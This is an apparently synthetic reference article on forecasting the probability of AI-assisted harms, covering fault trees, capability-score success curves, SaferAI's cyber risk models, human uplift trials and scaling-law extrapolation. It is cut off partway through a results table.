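# Forecasting AI harm probabilities for the next generation of models

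## Fault trees, capability and what a forecast must supply

Developers release new general-purpose AI models several times a year. Each new model can usually do more than the one it replaces, and some of its capabilities are useful to criminals. Forecasting AI harm probabilities means estimating, before a developer has trained its next model, how likely a particular harm will be once people can use that model. The estimates come from risk models that break a harm into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities into one figure. Where an AI model could help with a step, that step's probability depends on how capable the AI model is, so the forecaster has to estimate the capability of a model that nobody has built yet.

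### A theft in three steps

Suppose criminals use an AI model to help them steal money from a company. They have to get into the company's network, find their way to the payment system, and move money out before anyone stops them. If they fail at any of these steps, the theft fails.

A fault tree is a diagram of this reasoning, drawn from the top down. At the top is the unwanted outcome, here the theft, which engineers call the top event. Below it are the events that would combine to cause it, and below those are their own causes, down to the basic events, which are simple enough for the analyst to give each a probability directly. Gates join the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does.

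Suppose the criminals get in with probability 0.5, reach the payment system with probability 0.4 once they are in, and get the money out with probability 0.2 once they have reached it. The theft needs all three steps, so the gate is an AND gate and the top event has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, a 1981 manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells analysts to define the second input as "B given the occurrence of A" wherever the first event changes the conditions for the second. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is correct only if the events are independent.

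Another route to the same loss is a forged invoice that a clerk pays, which has probability 0.05 and requires no break-in. The theft, which is the tree's top event, is now the output of an OR gate with two inputs, the three-step intrusion (probability 0.04) and the invoice. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, so the probability of theft is 0.088. Adding 0.04 and 0.05 gives nearly the same result, 0.09. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), analysts usually calculate the probability of each smallest combination of basic events that suffices for the top event, then add these probabilities. This approximation works because most failure probabilities in engineering are below 0.1. Steps that an AI model assists may have higher probabilities, which would make the approximation inaccurate. Two routes at 0.6 each,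 for example, would add up to 1.2.

Nuclear engineers were the first to try the method on a large scale. No commercial reactor of the types covered by the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had ever melted its fuel, so a group under Norman Rasmussen of MIT built up the probability from failure data on pumps, pipes, valves and operators, and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, an outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the technique regained favour only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which involved two contributors to meltdown risk that the 1975 study had identified. In a warning directly relevant to forecasting, the 1975 study also cautioned against multiplying its per-plant figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the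 year 2000, because reactors would have changed by then.

The NRC expected later reactors to be safer, but a newer AI model may well increase the risk of AI-assisted harm, and model generations are months apart. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the nuclear engineers' practice of tracing pathways to harm but changes much of the rest. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands about an order of magnitude wide, because there are no failure records from which to derive point probabilities. The likelihood formula is an AND gate with three inputs, multiplying the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does.

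They also object to relying on fault trees alone. An engineer can list the parts of a power grid, but an AI system can fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. The objection is sound. A tree gives the probability of harm only by the routes its author thought of, which limits what any figure in this field can mean. Experts at a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reached much the same conclusion, that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds.

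### From a fixed number to a curve

An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but an analyst can't look up the 0.5 probability of the criminals getting into the network, because it depends on what their AI model can do. To let the probability vary with the model's ability, the analyst needs a capability score, a single number that measures that ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides such scores. It fits one scale to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), so that two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, gives the index's two fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

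A success curve then turns a score into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − m)))

Here c is the capability score and p(c) is the capability-conditioned probability, meaning the probability of the basic event given that score. The midpoint m is the score at which the criminals succeed half the time. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(k), where k is the steepness. With k = 0.1, ten points multiply the odds by about 2.7. The larger k is, the fewer points it takes for the step to go from nearly hopeless to nearly certain.

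Ho and colleagues use the same function for benchmarks, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of m. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, uses a scale of ten points per unit of log-odds (k = 0.1). It defines a task's difficulty as the score at which an AI agent passes it half the time, so the difficulty is the function's midpoint.

The table applies the formula to the theft, leaving out the invoice. The scores and midpoints are invented, k is 0.1 throughout, and the row for a score of 150 reproduces the fixed numbers above.

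| Capability score | Get in (m = 150) | Reach payment system (m = 154) | Move money out (m = 164) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 160 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

In practice, some criminals succeed at a step without AI, so the curve has a floor above 0. A bank may also freeze a transfer however capable the AI is, so the curve has a ceiling below 1. With a ceiling of 0.8 and a floor of 0, the midpoint is the score at which the probability of success reaches 0.4.

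### Two forecasts, and they can fail separately

An estimate for the next model needs both a value for c and the curves, and it can be wrong even when the value is right. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the new model will score 160, but the true midpoint for moving the money out is 180 rather than 164. The probability of the three-step theft is then about 0.06, a third of the 0.19 in the table.

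Predicting c and estimating the curves require different evidence. Predicting c is a question about the AI industry, and analysts have years of benchmark results to work from. The curves also depend on thieves, clerks and banks, and capability tests provide little information about them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by calling capability scores inputs to a risk model rather than its output. Most published work on AI risk modelling deals with the curves, including the cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the kind of result this work aims to produce: if a model scores above some level on a benchmark,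 one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, though this doesn't predict when a model will reach that level.

Curves are especially hard to fit for steps that no present model helps with much. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every model tested so far is on the flat bottom of the curve, where many different midpoints fit the data about equally well. A forecaster has the same problem with a harmful step that today's models nearly always fail at. No one knows whether the bias carries over from benchmarks to real crimes, but if it does, the midpoint comes out too high and the forecast understates the probability of harm.

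A single overall score also misses some differences between skills, as Ho and colleagues concede. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Two models with the same score could therefore differ noticeably at a step that depends heavily on one skill.

### One score feeds every step

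In the row for 150, the probability of theft is 0.04. If the forecaster has misjudged only the first step, and the criminals get in with probability 0.73 instead of 0.5, the probability of theft rises to 0.058. If the score is wrong and the model comes out at 160, all three steps become easier and the probability of theft rises to 0.19. Separate mistakes about individual steps may cancel out, but a mistake about the score can't do so in a tree like this one, because every curve rises with capability.

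Engineers call a version of this problem common cause failure. In NASA's example, a system has several identical valves so that it still works if one fails, but a single manufacturing defect makes them all fail together. The 1975 reactor study needed an NRC appendix on the subject. In AI risk models, the shared cause is the AI model. Jackson and colleagues write that capabilities "tend to move in tandem", so a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Most current risk models still treat their parameters as independent, partly because estimating the correlations takes a lot of work. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have forty-five.

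Calculating every step's probability from one capability score is a simple way to represent much of that correlation, since the steps then rise and fall together without anyone having to estimate forty-five numbers. But the whole result then depends on that score. How much an error in the score changes the result depends on the gates and on where each step lies on its curve.

### Why anyone wants the number early

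A developer needs a forecast of c because some decisions have to be made before the model can be trained and tested. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, has the model, so protection against theft has to be in place by the time training produces something worth stealing. Safeguards against misuse take time to build and test. Deciding not to train a model saves nothing once the computation has been paid for. The risk model also takes time, because many of its probabilities come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists, which Jackson and colleagues describe as costly and slow.

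Many of these decisions depend on a policy threshold, a capability level at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or a halt. It is easy to confuse with a midpoint because both are scores on the same scale, but people choose a policy threshold, while a midpoint reflects how hard a step is and forecasters can only try to estimate it. The two needn't be close. On the curves in the table, a developer who would accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of the three-step theft would have to act at a score of about 143. That is below every midpoint, and at that score the criminals still fail at the first step two times out of three.

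That calculation started from a tolerable risk and worked back to a score. Developers mostly don't work this way. Murray and colleagues criticize the companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for capability but not for risk. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Working back from a limit like that to a score requires trusted curves relating scores to risk.

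There are three positions on how to proceed. The first is to extrapolate, as Ho and colleagues do in extending the trend in their capability scores to October 2028, though they call the forecast naive. The second is to distrust extrapolation because, as Wisakanto and colleagues argue, abilities can arrive in jumps for which no comparable history exists. The third is that a developer should measure the model while it trains and keep a safety margin, a gap between measured capability and the policy threshold wide enough to cover errors and whatever the model gains before the next test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closest to this third position, since their frameworks tie safeguards to the results of capability tests.

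## How risk models tie event probabilities to benchmark scores

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first attempts to plot the probability of real crimes against AI capability. Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

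### From a benchmark task to annual damage

A fault tree gives the probability that one attempt succeeds. To get from there to harm, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups each try the three-step theft from the previous section ten times a year, and each attempt has a 0.04 probability of succeeding and taking $500,000. The expected damage is 20 × 10 × 0.04 × $500,000, or $4 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to 12, the probability of success to 0.08 and the amount stolen per success to $600,000. No factor has more than doubled, but the expected damage is now $17.3 million a year, over four times as high.

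SaferAI models the probability of success like a fault tree. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. The model includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack, so an AND gate combines the steps. Where attackers can try two independent methods for one step, an OR gate combines the methods. A detailed tree of one company's network would be more precise, but it would represent only that company and might need more estimates than experts could supply. In the simplified model, an attacker may have to repeat the same kind of step several times during one attack, and the expert's single estimate has to cover all the repetitions.

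Values for a world without AI come from police and government statistics, security companies and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To account for AI, SaferAI needs a risk indicator for each factor, which is a measurable quantity it can use to infer that factor's value. The team reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI for marking. Of the two it kept, Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

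A model's score on this scale is the hardest task it can complete, assuming it can also complete all the easier ones. Real models fail some tasks that are easier than ones they complete, so placing them on the scale takes some approximation. The order of difficulty is also rough. Cybench's ranking depends on how long the fastest human team needed for each task, which makes a tedious task look like a hard one.

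Expert judgement links benchmark scores to probabilities. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, they considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could complete every task up to that level. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors, each expert made 50 of these estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. Interpolating between the five levels gives a curve that serves the same purpose as the logistic function in the previous section, but without assuming a formula.

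This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the SaferAI team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

An expert's best guess is usually the most likely value, which can be quite different from the average, so the best guesses shouldn't simply be multiplied together. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an expert's most likely number of attackers is 20 and the distribution runs from 10 to 120, the mean is 35. The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces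 a distribution of annual damage. Each draw uses only one expert so that the answers of someone who is pessimistic about every factor stay together.

### Results at three levels of capability

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares three levels of AI assistance to attackers. At the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI. At the second level, they have the best AI of late 2025, which completed 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. At the third, called saturation, they have AI that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks.

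In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raises expected damage above the baseline, and saturation raises it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage falls when attackers get the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall looks like an artefact. The experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value doesn't change.

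Because the factors multiply, SaferAI uses logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase. In the invented theft above, the doubled probability of success accounts for ln 2 / ln 4.32, or 47%, of the rise. In the nine real scenarios, no factor is consistently the largest contributor, and one that dominates in one scenario may contribute nothing in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. A forecaster who looks only at the probability of success will therefore miss some of the ways a better model causes damage.

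The bottleneck steps also change. In the ransomware scenario that the human experts estimated, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining extra privileges on a machine than at moving to other machines. With the best AI of late 2025, the order reverses. Getting in is the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it matters less at saturation. The step that most limits attacks today may therefore not be the one that most limits attacks with the next model, so analysts can't safely concentrate on it.

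Uncertainty grows as capability rises. The human experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their estimates of step probabilities did not, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. The distribution of total damage develops such a long upper tail that its mean is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

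The simulated experts show no such pattern. On the one scenario that allows a comparison, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the rise in total damage could be more than ten times as large. This suggests that the eight scenarios without human estimates understate both the damage and the uncertainty compared with what a human panel would have said, though the humans aren't necessarily right. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

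### The end of the scale

For the AI of late 2025, the experts could look at how attackers were using existing models. No model had reached saturation when they answered, so their figures for saturation are a forecast of how much an AI they had not seen would help criminals. The forecast is conditional on a model reaching that level and doesn't include a date. A later section covers whether models have since reached it.

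There are no estimates above saturation. An AI that barely completes the hardest task on the list gets the same score as one that could do far harder work, so the risk model returns the same damage for both. An analyst could extend a logistic curve past its last data point, though the result may be unreliable, but a curve interpolated between five estimates ends at the last one. This seriously limits forecasts for the next AI model, which is the one most likely to exceed the hardest task.

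The shape of the curves depends partly on how SaferAI built the scale, even below the top. Estimated damage rises faster along BountyBench than along Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks or because, as the team concedes, the five tasks it chose from BountyBench cover a wider range of difficulty. In that second case, a different choice of tasks would have produced a different steepness.

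### Asking for the total instead

Critics of the method argue that experts should estimate the total damage directly. A specialist with a full description of an AI model can consider effects that two benchmark scores and a product of fixed factors leave out. For example, more criminals will take up an attack if it becomes very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Such effects could change the total by more than an error in any one step.

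SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts who estimate a total may each have a different attack in mind, and nobody can then see why their answers differ. A total also doesn't show where the damage comes from, so it doesn't help a defender decide which step to protect. But the researchers concede that they don't know whether better estimates of each step still produce a better total once they are multiplied together. The critics also make a good point about agreement. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a risk model hides this disagreement by using the combination its organisers chose.

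Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The researchers, who work at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They based their questions on a hypothetical study result rather than a benchmark score. Respondents had to assume the study had found that, with access to frontier AI, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop a rare and very powerful type of exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they also had to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

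Under that assumption, annual expected damage from the first major attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in a simple risk model that combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage caused. Respondents' direct estimates implied a three- to fivefold increase in risk. The median respondent's probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

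The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the total. They disagreed much more about individual parameters, particularly how willing states would be to launch such an attack and what mid-level attackers could do. This is the reverse of what SaferAI's researchers report about narrow questions. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per wave, too few to settle the dispute, and people may have agreed on the total only because their disagreements about its parts cancelled out. This uncertainty is a reason to ask both kinds of question and look into any mismatch.

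Stating the capability in terms of what people can do, rather than as a benchmark score, spares respondents from guessing what solving a puzzle means for a criminal. But somebody has to run the imagined study, or forecast its result, before the estimate can be applied to an actual model. The median expert expected AI to reach the stated capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at developing exploits than earlier models. The damage estimate may still hold if the capability arrives early, since it was conditional on the capability. But the survey gives values only for the situations with and without the capability, so the values for intermediate levels are unknown.

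### Fixed defences and missing incidents

SaferAI's curves assume that attackers improve while defenders carry on as before, which the team justifies by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. The curves also assume that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, with no effective safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from using those capabilities, an analyst could multiply the added damage by 0.1, but the published models contain no such term. Like any fault tree, the models also omit unforeseen kinds of attack, which lowers the total, so it isn't obvious whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

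The simulation also draws an expert's factors independently, which can underestimate expected harm when the factors rise together. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each and one with 300 costing $3 million each. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × $2 million, or $400 million, but the true expectation is the average of $100 million and $900 million, or $500 million. SaferAI could model these correlations, but estimating them badly might not improve the result.

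No one has yet checked these models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues point out that there are few data on harm directly linked to AI. Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so even the baseline probabilities are poorly supported. Comparing predicted damage with annual losses would be a simple but inconclusive test, because SaferAI's estimates assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly changed, the model might be wrong, or criminals might just have been slow to adopt AI.

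### Measuring the whole attack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use nearly the same product but combine attackers and attempts into one number of attacks per year. They want a minimum policy threshold that applies to every AI company. The best models had by then completed about 93% of Cybench, so the researchers chose a different risk indicator, a test in which an AI agent tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six.

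Here an analyst can count successes at the whole task instead of asking experts for the probability of each step and multiplying the answers. But with only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 0.56. The rate also depends on how much computation the agent may use, and performance was still improving at the largest amount tested.

A simulated network also differs from a real company. Anterola and colleagues also multiply SaferAI's step probabilities for ransomware against small businesses and get about 0.08, while the estimate from the simulated network is 0.6 for Mythos Preview. The figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different attacks. But an analyst who wants a probability for this general type of intrusion has to choose between them, and the choice changes the expected damage by a factor of seven.

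To express the added harm in dollars, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then use their own judgment to set how much AI would increase the number of attacks and, for some types, the success rate. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in damage, nearly three quarters of it from low-skill crime such as phishing. Finally, they multiply the damage by a factor for access, which is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for a freely downloadable model. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's AI safety law SB 53, would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

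They don't claim that these amounts are accurate. The access multipliers are their own guesses, and they worked backwards from the $500 billion to get the baseline for each type of attack. The only conclusion they defend firmly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage. That conclusion holds even if the inputs they vary are quite wrong. With the lowest estimate of present losses, the added damage is still about $13.6 billion, and if better defences eliminated the entire low-skill part of the central estimate, $18 billion would remain. Checks like these can't test their judgements about how much AI helps criminals, which nobody has measured.

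### Where a high score may change nothing

Anterola and colleagues give no damage figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to count attacks and losses, but the rate of sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. The number of attempts, the probability of success and the casualties per attack are therefore all hypothetical. Experts can still estimate them, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

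Most of the available tests also measure knowledge, but the main obstacles are physical work and hands-on skill. Suppose success requires both a knowledge step with probability 0.5 and a practical step with probability 0.01, so the top event has a probability of 0.005. An AI that made the knowledge step certain would raise this only to 0.01. However, Anterola and colleagues note that some practical steps have alternative routes, which makes them OR gates, so a simple product understates the risk. They add that laboratory automation may be reducing the practical obstacles.

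They found no biological test that covers the whole chain, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been checked by more than one company. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the chain. In these trials, people given Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the published ratios have no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later dip could both be noise.

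A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 shows how much test scores can differ from real-world results. By mid-2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. Claude Opus 4, released that May, scored about 35% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Anterola and colleagues put the expert baseline at about 22%. In the trial, 153 novices did practical laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

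If the two groups were nearly equal in size, that is four successes against five. With so few, the trial can't show that AI was useless. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success, or cut it sharply. The result also applies only to mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more. Still, anyone who had estimated the probability of success from the models' virology scores would have expected a large difference, and the trial found no sign of one.

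Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using human trials to draw the curves. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. An analyst would then fit a regression to the results for older models:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark results in days, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. Benchmarks unrelated to real uplift would get weights near zero, which a panel of experts can't guarantee.

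So far this is only a proposal, and the public data could hardly support a fit. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list contain a total of nine uplift ratios, spread across several tasks. Two of these, 2.1 and 1.5, are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on what they describe as the same planning task. If repeat measurements of one model differ by that much, nine ratios can't precisely determine the weights of even a few benchmarks.

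A fault tree also needs probabilities, and multiplying a probability by an uplift ratio can give a result above 100%. For example, a step that succeeds 60% of the time without AI would succeed 120% of the time with an uplift of 2. Running the regression on log-odds, as a logistic success curve does, would avoid this, provided the trials measured how many people completed the task. Several of the listed studies instead graded the quality of written plans, and a plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

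Vaccaro and colleagues would make trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. That threshold is too coarse for a step in an AND gate, because doubling one step's probability doubles the probability of the top event. Hong and colleagues' trial would enter the regression with a ratio of about 0.8, obtained with models that outscored virologists on written tests. Finding out whether 2026 models do better would take another trial, but large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers may release the next model before they finish.

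## The case for extrapolating from scaling trends

AI performance has improved along fairly smooth curves for years, and extending a curve takes an afternoon, while human trials take months. The best-established curve is for training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Loss falls as developers use more computation for training, and it falls so regularly that a formula based on small models also works for much larger ones. Researchers count this computation in FLOP, the arithmetic operations the chips carry out.

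Criminals would use a model for the tasks it can do, so a forecaster filling in a fault tree has to predict the next model's task performance rather than its training loss. The case for extrapolation therefore depends on whether task performance changes with scale nearly as regularly as training loss does.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from much smaller models, which it had trained in the same way. For the loss, it used the formula

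L(C) = aC^b + L₀

C is training computation, and L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation OpenAI used. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. OpenAI measured how often its smaller models solved each problem, this time using models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

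−mean(ln pass rate) = A × C^(−B)

where A and B are positive constants. Suppose models with a millionth of GPT-4's computation solve a problem 1% of the time, and models with a thousandth solve it 10% of the time. The left-hand side has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3, while computation has grown a thousandfold. Another thousandfold increase should halve it again to 1.15, which is a pass rate of 32%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close, and says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

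This is good evidence for extrapolation, because OpenAI committed to its prediction in advance and the gap in computation was large. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model had solved at least once. The 15 problems it set aside most resemble the harmful steps that today's models nearly always fail at. HumanEval is also no longer useful for forecasting, since OpenAI's later model o4-mini scored 99% on it, according to Epoch AI.

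One trend in the same report did not continue. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better. That kind of mistake would be dangerous in a risk model, because the forecaster would have predicted that a capability was fading just before it improved.

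### Using other people's models

OpenAI had trained a series of models by one method and knew how much computation each had used. Outside researchers mostly have to work with whatever models developers release. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen used public models from several developers to relate training computation to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. He could predict the average score over many tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. This is only partly encouraging for anyone building a fault tree, because a basic event is more like a single task than an average of many.

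One difficulty is that developers get very different results from the same amount of computation. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), correctly answered 31% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-2 was trained with about a seventeenth of BLOOM's computation and correctly answered 58%.

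In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predict a model's performance from its other benchmark scores instead of from computation. They call the result an observational scaling law because they observe existing models rather than training a series for the purpose.

They start with a table of 77 models and eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. The models come from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's three Llama 2 models.

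A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so much of the information in the eight scores is redundant. Principal component analysis summarizes the scores by finding the weighted combination that varies most from model to model, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together the three explain about 97%.

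Three equations connect computation, capability and the task that the forecaster cares about:

S_m = γB_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

E_m ≈ hσ(βᵀS_m + α)

B_m is the list of model m's error rates on the eight benchmarks, and γ contains the weights that turn them into S_m, the three capability measures. The middle equation relates these measures to C_m, the model's training computation. In the last equation, E_m is the model's error rate on the target task, σ is the logistic function from the first section of this reference, and βᵀS_m is a weighted sum of the three measures. The constant h allows for lucky guesses, which keep the error rate below 1 even for a model with no ability at the task. In most cases the best fit was h = 1.

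Only the middle equation has constants that depend on the family f. This expresses the central hypothesis that developers differ in how much capability they get from their computation, but that two models with the same capabilities will do about equally well on the target task whoever made them. Within a family, the middle equation fits well, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation in the first component.

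To test the method, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curves to 47 models that were trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of the other 30. These predictions were much more accurate than ones based on computation, even for some tasks that other researchers had called emergent.

They also tried agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions instead of answering one question. They held out the top tenth of models on two benchmarks (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the held-out models' scores accurately, even though those scores were more than ten percentage points higher than any in the fit. The result is impressive, but it depends on very few models. In the fitted weights, programming skill was an important predictor of success as an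 agent on both benchmarks.

The test on future models is more convincing. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and, four months later, checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though the researchers called one set "a bit off".

Even so, this method can't yet forecast the performance of a model that nobody has trained. Ruan and colleagues had a curve for predicting performance on the target tasks from a capability score, but they needed the newer models' results on standard benchmarks to get that score. *Sloth* (2024), by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, comes a little closer. It pools information across model families so that a forecaster can predict a large model's performance from the computation used to train it, but the forecaster still needs results from a smaller model in the same family.

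### Starting from the release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) supply the missing value in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by starting from the date on which a developer will release the model. They use two equations:

z = ut + v

y = σ(ez + f)

Here t is the release date, z is general capability, y is the benchmark score, and u, v, e and f are constants. They fit the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. They fit the S-shaped curve to every model, because they expect weak and strong models to follow the same relation between capability and score. This fit therefore uses far more data than the straight-line fit.

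They tried Ruan and colleagues' first principal component and the Chatbot Arena Elo rating as measures of general capability. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating rises when it wins, and it rises more for beating a strong opponent.

The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted by release date into four groups. It fitted the equations to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. An error of 0.082 is about eight percentage points.

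| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
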